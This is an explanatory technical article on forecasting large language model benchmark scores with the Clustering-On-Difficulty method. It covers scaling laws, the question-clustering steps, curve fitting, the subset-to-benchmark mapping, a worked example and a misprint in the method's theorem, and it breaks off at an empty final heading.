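# Forecasting benchmark scores by clustering questions with similar scaling curves

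## Why a single scaling curve often misfits a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models use benchmarks to judge finished models, and they also want to predict a model's score before paying to train it. They usually have several small models, built the same way with far less computation, and try to predict a much larger target model's score from these.

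Forecasting a large model's scores from smaller models can save a lot of computation. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from eight models with 122 million to 12 billion. Training compute, written $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. By the figures they list, the eight smaller models together used about 5% of the large model's training compute. Their 7-billion model alone took 52,800 GPU-hours, which suggests roughly 4 million for the 70-billion model.

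Clustering-On-Difficulty (COD) is a forecasting method from the company ByteDance that Xu and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It fits a separate curve to each group of similar questions. Fitting one curve to the whole benchmark is more common, but it fails more often than the regularity of training would suggest.

### Smooth losses, uneven scores

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average negative log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, write this loss scaling law as

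$$L = cN^{-\alpha} + L_0,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L_0$ is a remainder that no model can get rid of. Subtract $L_0$, plot on logarithmic axes, and the points lie on a straight line that anyone can extend.

On many benchmarks, small models score zero or no better than guessing over a wide range of compute, and then scores begin to climb. Researchers call this emergence. It leaves forecasters with little useful data, because scores at chance level give almost no indication of when the climb will start. In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained twelve small models and found that on most of their benchmarks a model needed more than $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs to beat guessing, which left only three models to fit a curve through.

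Some of that flatness comes from coarse measurement. A model that answers a question correctly once in ten thousand tries will almost surely score zero on a single try. Sampling many answers and measuring the share that are correct, called the pass rate, can detect such small probabilities. Hu and colleagues sampled up to 100,000 answers per question and found success probabilities of around $10^{-5}$ in small models, rising steadily with size. But their technique only works where guessing scores about zero. On multiple-choice exams, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and the flat stretch remained until pre-training loss dropped below about 2.2.

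Answer loss is the negative log of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, given the question. If a question has exactly one right answer and the model states it without any working, the pass rate equals $e^{-\text{answer loss}}$. Du and colleagues point out that pre-training loss, by contrast, averages over every document in the training text, and a model can do well on that average while doing badly on material like the benchmark's.

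### Two routes from compute to a score

Forecasters either go through loss or go straight from compute to accuracy.

Chen and colleagues go through loss. They fit a power law from compute to pre-training loss, then a straight line from loss to score:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C}{C_N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad P(L) = w_0 + w_1 L.$$

They fit the line to checkpoints (copies of each model saved partway through training) that beat guessing by at least five points. Checkpoints provide many more data points than finished models would. Using models of up to 3 billion parameters, they forecast the score of a 7-billion-parameter model to within a relative error of 5%, and that of a 13-billion-parameter model to within 10%.

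*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) took a similar approach but used answer loss instead of pre-training loss. Meta trained models with $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, extrapolated over four orders of magnitude, and only slightly underestimated its flagship model's performance. It also used older, larger models to fit the relationship between loss and accuracy. Xiao, Cai and colleagues did much the same in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), with an S-shaped curve for that relationship, because most of their own small models still scored near chance.

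The direct method fits accuracy to compute without using loss. Chen and colleagues object that equal compute can produce quite different scores, depending on model size, the amount of text and the training schedule. Their own direct fits also did worse than their two-step fits, which forecast loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found the opposite. When curves were fitted on models of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and tested on larger ones, the direct curves forecast better, even though the two-step curves often matched the small models more closely. The paper attributes this to errors in the forecast loss, which grow when the second step converts loss to accuracy. The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues' direct curve was a bare power law, with no floor at chance level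 and no ceiling at 100%, so it was easy to beat.

Xu and colleagues compare COD with four baselines drawn from these two routes:

- *Loss-intermediate* is the route of Chen and colleagues. It forecasts the target model's loss and reads off a score from the relation between the small models' losses and scores.
- *Exponential end-to-end* fits benchmark accuracy directly to compute with an exponential-based curve. Xu and colleagues' definition includes no formula; the curve is probably something close to $e^{-aC^{-b}}$. They credit Xiao and colleagues, which is odd, because that procedure goes through answer loss.
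- *Pass-rate end-to-end* fits the pass rate over 100 attempts, where the exponential baseline fits ordinary accuracy. It follows Hu and colleagues, who model the pass rate as $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$. Xu and colleagues measure its error on the pass rate too, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.
- *BNSL*, the broken neural scaling law, fits a curve that can change slope several times.

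Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, define BNSL as

$$y - a = b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \bigl((x/d_i)^{1/f_i} + 1\bigr)^{-c_i f_i}.$$

Here $y$ is a measure such as the error rate, and $x$ is compute or another quantity that grows. On logarithmic axes, the curve consists of $n+1$ nearly straight segments joined by $n$ bends, called breaks. Each factor $B_i$ adds one break, where $d_i$ sets its location, $c_i$ sets how much the slope changes, and $f_i$ sets how sharp the bend is. In a comparison of five formulas, BNSL extrapolated best on 75% of the language tasks.

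A curve with enough breaks can pass through almost any smooth set of points, but it cannot locate a sharp break beyond the points used to fit it. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, performance turned sharply upward at about 415 training examples, and they could forecast the rest of the curve only with runs of 720 examples or more. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed points up to 415 examples.

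### What averaging does to a curve

A benchmark's scaling curve can have breaks even when the curves for its individual questions have none. For example, an invented benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. All questions in a group have the same pass rate, $e^{-C_0/C}$, where $C$ is compute. This rate climbs once from 0 toward 100% and passes 37% when compute reaches $C_0$, which is $10^{19}$ FLOPs for the easy questions, $10^{22}$ for the medium ones and $10^{25}$ for the hard ones.

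| Training compute (FLOPs) | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Whole benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10^{19}$ | 37 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| $10^{20}$ | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| $10^{21}$ | 99 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| $10^{22}$ | 100 | 37 | 0 | 46 |
| $10^{23}$ | 100 | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| $10^{24}$ | 100 | 99 | 0 | 66 |
| $10^{25}$ | 100 | 100 | 37 | 79 |
| $10^{26}$ | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97 |

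Each group's score rises once and then levels off, but the average rises in three stages, with plateaus near one third and two thirds. A developer whose small models stop at $10^{21}$ FLOPs would see scores of 0, 12, 30 and 33% and conclude that the benchmark tops out at about a third, yet a model with a hundred times the compute scores 63%. Another developer, with scores of 33, 46 and 63% from runs of $10^{21}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs, might extend the line and expect about 80% at $10^{24}$, where the actual score is 66%. BNSL could fit the whole curve, but only with data from every rise and plateau.

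Splitting the questions into groups partly helps here. With runs up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the medium group's score has started to rise, and a curve with a single rise is the right shape for extrapolating it. The hard group's score is still zero, so there is no trend to fit, and its contribution to the benchmark score has to be estimated another way.

If a benchmark's questions are spread evenly in difficulty, its average score rises smoothly rather than in steps, and a single curve may fit it well. In practice, Hu and colleagues found that easy questions reached a pass rate of 1 on small models while pass rates on hard ones had barely changed, so a fit to the average could go wrong. They fitted a curve to each question instead.

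### COD's pilot study

Xu and colleagues begin their argument for grouping questions with three plots. The first two are about predicting benchmark scores from loss, and the third is about how questions differ.

Predicting benchmark scores from loss assumes that models with equal loss get equal scores. Xu and colleagues plotted accuracy against training loss for models of several sizes on CEval, presumably the Chinese examination benchmark C-Eval, and found that smaller models can beat larger ones at the same loss. They suggest that a small model generalizes better because it needs more training steps to reach a given loss. They also used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, to compare a constant learning rate with a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the rate during training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At equal loss, the model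 on the cosine schedule always did worse, which they attribute to lower learning rates favoring memorization.

A simpler explanation may be the amount of training text. Shrinking the learning rate tends to reduce training loss quickly, so the cosine model had probably trained on less text by the time it reached any given loss. Both plots would then show that, at equal loss, models trained on more text tend to score better.

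Other groups have looked for the size effect and found either none or the reverse. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text. On twelve datasets, including C-Eval and GSM8K, scores followed the same curve against loss at all three sizes. They did find one exception consistent with COD among Meta's older LLaMA models, where the 65-billion-parameter model scored lower early in its training than smaller ones at equal loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused it. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models scored higher at equal loss, though it also found that further training improves a model after its loss has stopped falling, which fits Xu and colleagues' explanation. Models with equal loss evidently can score differently, but whether the larger or smaller ones score higher seems to depend on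 the setup.

How much this hurts a forecast depends on how the forecaster uses loss. Chen and colleagues pool checkpoints from models of different sizes, so a size effect would distort their line directly. This matters much less for a forecaster who uses only finished models, all trained on the same schedule and with text in proportion to their size. The two plots also don't apply to the versions that rely on answer loss. Xu and colleagues object to those versions because answer loss on a benchmark is itself hard to forecast, since it is subject to emergence and uneven difficulty just as accuracy is.

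For the last plot, Xu and colleagues drew accuracy against compute for three clusters of questions from BBH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. The curves clearly differ in where they start to rise, how steeply they rise and how high they get. The invented example would predict these differences, but they are weak evidence that clustering improves forecasts. Xu and colleagues had formed the clusters by grouping questions whose pass rates change similarly from one small model to the next, so different clusters were almost bound to have different curves. The plot does show that the differences within one benchmark are big enough to matter. We can only tell whether clustering helps by forecasting a large model's score and then training the model. In that test, COD's average error on the 70-billion-parameter model was 1.55 percentage points.

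OpenAI sorted questions into buckets by difficulty when it forecast GPT-4's coding score, and COD develops this idea further. It groups questions whose pass rates change similarly across the small models and fits one curve to each group. It extrapolates only the curves that rise steadily toward a high enough ceiling, which gives a forecast for part of the benchmark. Another fitted function converts that partial score into a score for the whole benchmark, including the questions that no small model could answer.

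## How clustering on difficulty turns small-model results into a forecast

To forecast with COD, a developer needs a series of small models, many sampled answers from each model to every benchmark question, and an estimate of the target model's training compute. Scores from an existing large model also help. Xu and colleagues published the current version of the procedure in March 2026.

### The small models

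The eight small models and the target use the same architecture (Meta's Llama 3.1), mix of training text, and learning-rate schedule, which holds the rate constant after a short warm-up. The best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text a model processes in each training step) change with scale, so Xu and colleagues searched for good values on small models and extrapolated them to larger ones with power laws.

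Training text grows in proportion to the FLOPs a model needs per token. A model that needs twice as many FLOPs per token also trains on twice as much text, so it uses four times the compute. Each level of compute therefore corresponds to one model size and one amount of text. This largely answers Chen and colleagues' objection that equal compute can produce quite different scores, as long as the target model follows the same rule.

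Multiplying FLOPs per token by tokens gives about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs for the smallest of the eight models and $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter target needs $3.8 \times 10^{24}$, so COD has to extrapolate its curves to 27 times the compute of their last data point.

### Measuring each question's difficulty

Each small model answers every question 100 times. The models have not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt begins with three to eight solved examples, depending on the benchmark.

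Sampling uses a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.7, which limits each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If the answer is a single token, and a wrong token has a probability of 75% while the right one has 10%, the model will fail on every attempt because the right token is never sampled. The measured pass rate can therefore differ from the probability behind answer loss, which Xu and colleagues use to derive their curve.

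A pass rate measured from 100 attempts is still somewhat noisy. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Pass rates also fluctuate during training, partly because of the text the model has just seen. To reduce both kinds of noise, Xu and colleagues also test the checkpoints just before and after the chosen one, 100 times each, and average the three results. With 300 attempts, the typical sampling error at a 50% pass rate falls to about 3 points.

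A question's difficulty vector is the list of its pass rates on the small models, in order of model size. A fairly hard question might have the vector

$$(0,\ 0,\ 0.01,\ 0.02,\ 0.04,\ 0.09,\ 0.26,\ 0.34),$$

which means that the smallest two models never answered it correctly and the 12-billion model did so in 34% of attempts. Ideally the numbers rise from left to right. On some questions they go up and down, which Xu and colleagues put down to unstable measurements or to fluctuations during training.

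An appendix to the paper describes the difficulty vectors as nine-dimensional, but eight small models should give eight entries, and Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The ninth entry should not come from the target model, because the paper says that COD does not use the target's results. If it did, COD would be sorting questions by the results it is meant to forecast, and its reported errors would be too low. The nine may be a slip, since the paper's table of models has nine columns, one of them for the target.

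### Setting aside zero-pass questions

A zero-pass question is one that no small model ever answers correctly, so its difficulty vector is all zeros. COD removes these questions before clustering because zeros contain no trend to extrapolate, and a larger model might get such a question right every time or never.

Zero-pass questions would also worsen the forecasts for other questions. Grouping them with hard questions that the small models occasionally solve would lower the cluster's average and distort its curve.

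Whether a question counts as zero-pass depends partly on luck. If only the 12-billion-parameter model can answer a question, and it succeeds on average once in 100 attempts, the chance that it fails all 100 attempts is 37%. Over 300 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. The two extra checkpoints therefore make it possible to cluster many more very hard questions, though they cannot help with a question whose right answer the top-p setting excludes.

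The size of the small models matters more. Xu and colleagues found that COD works less well when the target has only about 10 billion parameters. The largest of the small models then has around 2 billion, and on too many questions the small models still score zero or have only just started to improve.

### Grouping the remaining questions

COD next groups questions whose difficulty vectors are close together. Xu and colleagues wanted an algorithm that keeps each cluster tight and finds the number of clusters itself. The common K-means algorithm needs that number in advance. The DBSCAN algorithm joins points into one cluster whenever a chain of close neighbors connects them, so the two ends of a cluster can be far apart. Benchmark questions carry this risk because they tend to run from easy to hard without clear gaps.

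They modified a clustering algorithm called MeanShift. Ordinary MeanShift treats each question as a point in space, with its pass rates as coordinates, and finds places where points crowd together. Lee and Gramfort implement it in *_mean_shift.py*, a file in the free Python library scikit-learn. The program draws a ball of fixed radius around a starting point, moves the center to the average of the points inside, and repeats this until the center settles. It does the same from many starting points, and many of the balls end up in the same few crowded places. If two final centers are less than one radius apart, the program keeps only the one with more points around it. It then assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest center.

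This can leave stragglers. By default, scikit-learn's *MeanShift* assigns every point to a cluster, even a point that lies outside all the balls. A straggler's pass rates may change with scale quite differently from those of the cluster it joins. COD deals with this by running MeanShift repeatedly:

1. Run MeanShift with radius $R$ on all questions that do not yet belong to a cluster.
2. Release every question that lies farther than $R$ from the center of its new cluster.
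3. Dissolve every new cluster with fewer than $K = 10$ questions.
4. Go back to the first step with the questions that are still free, and stop when a round changes nothing.

A cluster that survives a round keeps its members, and later rounds cluster only the remaining questions. Questions at the edge of a large cluster can therefore form their own cluster. Each cluster must have at least ten questions because the average of a very small cluster would be unstable.

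The radius adapts to the benchmark, up to a limit:

$$R = \min(\text{estimated bandwidth at quantile } 0.1,\ 0.3).$$

In MeanShift, the bandwidth is the radius of the ball. Lee and Gramfort's code estimates it with a quantile of 0.1. For each question, the program finds the nearest tenth of all questions and measures the distance to the farthest of them. The bandwidth is the average of these distances. On MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, the nearest tenth is 500 questions. The default quantile in scikit-learn's *estimate_bandwidth* is 0.3, which would include 1,500 questions and produce a larger radius and looser clusters.

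The limit of 0.3 still allows questions in the same cluster to differ a fair amount. Each vector has eight entries, so a question at that distance from the center could differ from it by 30 percentage points on one model, or by about 11 points on each of the eight. Two questions on opposite sides of a cluster could be 0.6 apart.

Distance also ignores the order of the models. Xu and colleagues give an example with four models and a cluster center at (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Questions at (0, 0, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0, 0, 0.5) are equally far from the center, but only the first fits the cluster's pattern well, since its success begins on the larger models. They considered smoothing each vector along the series of models to correct for this, but did not do so in their experiments.

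Some questions don't fit into any cluster. In an earlier version of the paper, these outliers made up from 3% of questions on MATH to 34% on BBH.

### Fitting the curves and choosing among them

For each cluster, COD averages the pass rates of its questions on each small model. This gives one accuracy per model, or eight points to fit. The curve is

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b} - c},$$

where $y$ is the cluster's accuracy at training compute $C$. Xu and colleagues derive it from a power law for answer loss. It has four parameters:

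- $g$ is the floor, the accuracy that a model gets by guessing. When compute is very small, the exponential term is close to zero and only $g$ remains.
- $c$ sets the ceiling. With unlimited compute, $aC^{-b}$ vanishes and accuracy approaches $g + (1-g)e^{-c}$. If $c = 0$, the ceiling is 100%. A positive $c$ allows for questions with ambiguous wording, or for gaps in the training text that no amount of compute will fill.
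- $b$ is the rate at which extra compute helps. Ten times the compute divides $aC^{-b}$ by $10^b$, so with $b = 0.3$ it halves.
- $a$ sets how much compute a model needs before accuracy climbs. A larger $a$ shifts the climb to higher compute.

Some of the fitted curves are poor guides to a much larger model. COD keeps only extrapolatable clusters, those that pass three tests:

$$a > 1, \qquad b > 0.1, \qquad 0 \le c < 1.$$

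Performance on a cluster with a very small $a$ or $b$ hardly improves with compute. The cluster may consist of questions on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or of easy questions that even the smallest model gets right. A large $c$ means the curve levels off early, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that extrapolation will be unreliable.

The test on the ceiling removes only extreme cases and leaves in many clusters that are far from fully solvable. If guessing scores zero, a value of $c$ just below 1 puts the ceiling at about 37%, so a cluster can pass even if its curve implies that no model will ever answer most of its questions correctly.

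The test on $a$ depends on the unit of compute. A curve with $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$ when compute is measured in units of $10^{20}$ FLOPs has $a = 3{,}000{,}000$ when compute is measured in single FLOPs. The curve is the same, but almost any growing cluster would pass the test in the smaller unit. A developer who wants to reuse the threshold has to use the same unit.

The questions in the extrapolatable clusters form the predictable subset. To forecast the score on this subset, COD evaluates each cluster's curve at the target's compute and averages the results, weighting each cluster by its number of questions.

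### From the subset to the whole benchmark

The last step uses a curve, which Xu and colleagues call a mapping, to convert accuracy on the predictable subset into accuracy on the whole benchmark. Each small model provides one data point for the curve, since both of its accuracies are known.

COD draws a cubic smoothing spline through these points. A spline consists of short cubic curves that join smoothly at places called knots, and more knots let it bend more often. *Smoothing splines*, a page in the documentation of the Python library SciPy, describes a common way to choose the knots. The program starts with no knots inside the range. If the curve fits too loosely, the program adds knots where the curve misses the points by most, and it repeats this until the fit is good enough. COD's threshold is a root-mean-square error of 0.005, so the curve typically misses its points by half a percentage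 point.

The spline also has to pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1) and be monotone, so that a higher accuracy on the subset never maps to a lower accuracy on the benchmark. An earlier version of COD used a single fourth-degree polynomial between the same two end points.

Xu and colleagues justified the end points in that earlier version by noting that a model scoring 0 or 100% on the whole benchmark must score the same on the subset. But the mapping predicts the whole-benchmark score from the subset score, and the same guarantee doesn't hold in that direction. A model could answer every question in the subset and still fail some of the rest, especially if the benchmark's answer key has mistakes, and one that fails the whole subset could still pick up points elsewhere by guessing. The end points are therefore convenient assumptions. The upper one matters more for forecasts because it pulls the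 curve upward in the region where a large model's score will lie.

The small models help little in that region because their scores are lower. COD therefore adds another point to the mapping from an existing large model, called the anchor. Xu and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. The anchor can differ in architecture, training data and compute because COD uses only its two accuracies. However, the relation between those accuracies must also hold for the model being forecast. If Qwen2-72B were unusually good at the questions outside the subset, the forecast for another model would be too high. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the anchor reduced the average error.

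### What happens to the unpredictable questions

By this stage, COD has left out four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Results on the small models | Point at which COD drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-pass | No correct answer in any attempt | Before clustering |
| Unclustered | A pattern that too few other questions share | After the last round of MeanShift |
| Flat | The cluster's accuracy hardly changes with compute | After fitting, because $a$ or $b$ is too small |
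| Low-ceiling | The cluster's curve levels off at a low accuracy | After fitting, because $c$ is too large |

None of these questions gets its own forecast. The mapping accounts for all of them together, even though they have little in common. The target model will almost certainly answer a flat question correctly if every small model does. It may or may not answer a zero-pass question correctly. An unclustered question may have a steady but rare upward trend.

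Xu and colleagues argue that the questions inside and outside the subset are of the same types and differ mainly in difficulty, so a model that does better on one group should do better on the other. This is plausible for hard questions that models start to answer correctly as they improve, but less plausible for questions on which accuracy goes up and down without a trend.

The main kind of excluded question depends on the benchmark. When Xu and colleagues sorted questions by the 12-billion-parameter model's score, many of the excluded MATH questions were hard ones with scores near zero. The mapping has to account for how many of these the target model will begin to solve. On BBH, the excluded questions spanned all levels of difficulty, and some had accuracies that oscillated and hardly improved with compute. There the mapping mostly has to estimate a contribution that may not grow much.

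The larger the subset, the smaller the mapping's possible error. If the subset contains a share $s$ of the questions and the target's accuracy on it is $x$, the score on the whole benchmark must lie between $sx$ and $sx + (1 - s)$. In the earlier version of the paper, the subset covered about 94% of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of professional and academic knowledge, so the range is only 6 percentage points wide. The subset covered about 81% of MATH, which gives a range of 19 points. It covered only about 52% of BBH, which gives a range of 48 points, so even a perfect forecast on that subset would by itself leave the total score quite uncertain.

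### A worked forecast

An invented benchmark with 100 questions shows how the steps fit together. Compute is in units of $10^{20}$ FLOPs, so the target model has $C = 38{,}000$. Ten questions are zero-pass. Clustering sorts the other 90 into three groups:

- Cluster A has 60 questions, with $g = 0$, $a = 3$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.05$.
- Cluster B has 20 questions, with $g = 0$, $a = 6$, $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0.1$.
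- A flat cluster has ten questions. Its accuracy stays near 40% on all the small models, and its $b$ is below 0.1.

Clusters A and B pass all three tests, but the flat cluster fails on $b$, so the predictable subset has 80 questions. The next table gives the accuracy on each of the two fitted curves at the compute used for the eight models Xu and colleagues trained and for their target model.

| Model size (parameters) | $C$ ($10^{20}$ FLOPs) | Cluster A (%) | Cluster B (%) | Predictable subset (%) |
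|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 million | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 238 million | 1.2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 411 million | 3.1 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 652 million | 6.9 | 18 | 2 | 14 |
| 973 million | 13.9 | 24 | 4 | 19 |
| 1.9 billion | 45.5 | 37 | 9 | 30 |
| 7 billion | 505 | 60 | 26 | 51 |
| 12 billion | 1,414 | 68 | 34 | 59 |
| 70 billion (forecast) | 38,000 | 84 | 59 | 78 |

The forecasts in the last row come from putting $C = 38{,}000$ into the two curves:

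$$y_A = e^{-3 \times 38{,}000^{-0.3} - 0.05} = e^{-0.127 - 0.05} \approx 0.84,$$

$$y_B = e^{-6 \times 38{,}000^{-0.25} - 0.1} = e^{-0.430 - 0.1} \approx 0.59.$$

Weighted by the number of questions, the forecast for the subset is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.84 + 20 \times 0.59}{80} \approx 0.78.$$

The 12-billion model gives the mapping one point, at 59% on the subset and 51% on the whole benchmark, because it correctly answers about 47 questions in the subset and four in the flat cluster. Suppose an anchor model scores 80% on the subset and 72% on the whole benchmark. The target's 78% on the subset lies between the two models' scores, close to the anchor's. A smooth curve through both points converts it to about 70% on the whole benchmark, which is COD's final forecast.

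This forecast includes an implicit guess about how many of the ten zero-pass questions, which no small model solved, the target will get right. The subset accounts for about 62 correct answers, so reaching the forecast of 70% requires eight more from the other 20 questions. If the flat cluster stays at 40%, it adds four, and the remaining four must come from the zero-pass questions. The only evidence for that second four is the anchor's score. If the other estimates hold, the target will score 66% if it solves none of the zero-pass questions and 76% if it solves all of them.

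Cluster B's accuracy reaches only 34% on the largest small model, so the data provide little information about where its curve will level off. A different curve, with $a = 7.2$, $b = 0.348$ and $c = 0.5$, stays within about one percentage point of the original on all eight small models and passes the same tests. Yet its ceiling is 61% rather than 90%, and it forecasts 50% for the target rather than 59%. Small errors in the measured pass rates could therefore change this cluster's forecast a lot. Switching curves changes the forecast for the whole subset by only about two points, because cluster B contains a quarter of its questions. Cluster A's forecast is less sensitive to such errors because its accuracy has already reached 68%.

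### Computing cost and settings

COD adds little to the cost of training the small models. Most of the extra work is in sampling the answers, and clustering takes almost no time in comparison. Xu and colleagues estimate the cost for a benchmark that takes one million tokens to run once. A hundred runs need 100 million tokens. Their 12-billion model trained on about 1.55 trillion tokens, and training on a token costs about three times as much as processing one in an evaluation. The extra cost is then

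$$\frac{100 \text{ million}}{1.55 \text{ trillion} \times 3} \approx 0.002\%$$

of the cost of training the 12-billion model.

This figure covers one checkpoint of one model. COD tests three checkpoints, and the other seven small models together need about as much arithmetic per token as the 12-billion model alone. Counting all three checkpoints and all eight models raises the figure about sixfold, to 0.013%. One million tokens is also small for a benchmark. Divided among MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, it would allow 83 tokens each, far too few for a prompt with five solved examples.

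Xu and colleagues tested COD on eight benchmarks with about 61,000 questions in total. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per question, sampling all the answers would take about 0.8% of the compute used to train the 12-billion-parameter model, or roughly 1,200 GPU-hours. It could take longer in practice, because generating text one token at a time tends to use the hardware less efficiently than training does. Running the anchor model takes additional compute, but it needs far fewer attempts. For a developer who would not otherwise train the small models, training them would take most of the compute, and the estimate assumes they already exist.

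The number of settings may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computing. Xu and colleagues list seven: the minimum cluster size, the quantile for the bandwidth, the limit on distance, the bounds on $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the error threshold for the mapping. They acknowledge that so many settings could make COD harder to apply to new cases, though they found that its forecasts were not very sensitive to them. A developer can avoid the three clustering settings by reusing clusters already computed for the same benchmark. Xu and colleagues regard the clusters as a property of the benchmark, independent of the models that answered it. That seems optimistic if the new models were trained on very different data, since a model trained on much more mathematics, for example, may do badly on different questions.

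## The theoretical case for fitting one curve to similar questions

COD fits the same formula to every cluster:

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}.$$

Xu and colleagues derive this formula in their Theorem 1. Their theoretical reason for clustering also comes from this derivation, since the formula is accurate for a set of questions only if the questions are about equally hard.

### From answer loss to accuracy

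Xu and colleagues assume that the average answer loss $\mu$ over a set of questions falls with training compute in the same way as pre-training loss:

$$\mu(C) = aC^{-b} + c.$$

The next step turns loss into a pass rate. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking the negative log turns that product into a sum, which is the answer loss. For a single question with answer loss $\ell$, the pass rate is therefore

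$$p = e^{-\ell}.$$

A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a pass rate of 61%, and a loss of 1.5 to 22%.

The last step adds guessing. Suppose a model solves a share $P$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing correctly. Its expected accuracy is

$$P + (1-P)g = g + (1-g)P.$$

Replacing $P$ with $e^{-\mu(C)}$ gives COD's formula, but the replacement is approximate. $P$ is the average of the questions' pass rates, while $e^{-\mu(C)}$ is the pass rate of an imaginary question with average loss. The two are equal only when every question has the same loss.

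### The gap that clustering shrinks

If two questions have losses of 0.5 and 1.5, their average pass rate is 41.5%. Applying the formula to their average loss of 1 gives $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%, which is 4.7 percentage points too low. With losses of 0.9 and 1.1, the average loss is still 1, but the estimate is only 0.2 points too low.

A short expansion shows why. Write each loss as $\mu + d_i$, where $d_i$ is the question's distance from the average. Then

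$$e^{-\ell_i} = e^{-\mu}\left(1 - d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}d_i^2 - \dots\right).$$

Averaged over all the questions, the $d_i$ cancel and their squares become the variance of the losses, $\sigma^2$. The gap is therefore about

$$\frac{e^{-\mu}\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This gives 0.046 for the first pair, whose true gap is 0.047, and 0.002 for the second. The gap depends on the variance, so it is about 25 times smaller when the losses are five times closer together.

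On a whole benchmark, the average pass rate can be much higher than the pass rate implied by the average loss. If half the questions have a pass rate of 90% and half have 10%, the average is 50%, but the average loss corresponds to only 30%. Fitting separate curves to the two halves would remove this gap.

Other research has found that averaging unlike questions changes a curve's shape. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined how success grows when a model gets more attempts at each problem. For each problem, the negative log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The negative log of the average success rate fell much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems were extremely hard. *EdgeBench* (2026), by contrast, includes a theorem that when many tasks have S-shaped learning curves with similar midpoints and speeds, their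 average is a single S-shaped curve. Neither result concerns training compute, but both suggest that the case for grouping similar questions does not depend on COD's exact formula.

COD groups questions by pass rate, though, and similar pass rates do not always mean similar losses. Two questions with pass rates of 47% and 53% have almost the same loss, and the formula's estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of their average pass rate. Two with pass rates of 2% and 8% are just as close by COD's measure, but their average pass rate is 5% while their average loss corresponds to 4%, so the formula underestimates their accuracy by a fifth. A question with a pass rate of zero has infinite loss, which is another reason to remove such questions before fitting.

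### A misprint in the theorem

The published theorem instead gives the gap as $\sigma^2/(2\mu)$ and defines $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as the mean and variance of answer loss, which is wrong. The lemma behind the theorem compares the ordinary mean of $n$ positive numbers with their geometric mean, the $n$th root of their product. Its $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of those numbers, which in this case are pass rates. Xu and colleagues apparently carried the symbols over to losses by mistake.

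The next table compares the expressions for three pairs of questions.

| Losses of the two questions | True gap | $e^{-\mu}\sigma^2/2$, from losses | $\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, from pass rates (lemma) | $\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, from losses (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.400 |

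In the last row, the printed version gives a gap of 40 percentage points for two questions whose average pass rate is 2.5%. The other two approximations are also less accurate there, because they work best when the questions are alike.

The misprint does not affect COD's forecasts. The formula COD fits omits the gap, and COD estimates $a$, $b$, $c$ and $g$ directly from the measured accuracies, so it never calculates $\sigma^2/(2\mu)$.

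Leaving out the gap can still matter if the variance of the losses changes with compute. If the variance is constant, the gap multiplies $e^{-\mu}$ by a constant, and a slightly smaller $c$ corrects for it. If the variance shrinks as models grow, the multiplier changes with compute. The fit then has to adjust $a$ and $b$ to compensate, and the adjustment may be wrong for models larger than the small ones used in the fit.

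### Does answer loss follow a power law?

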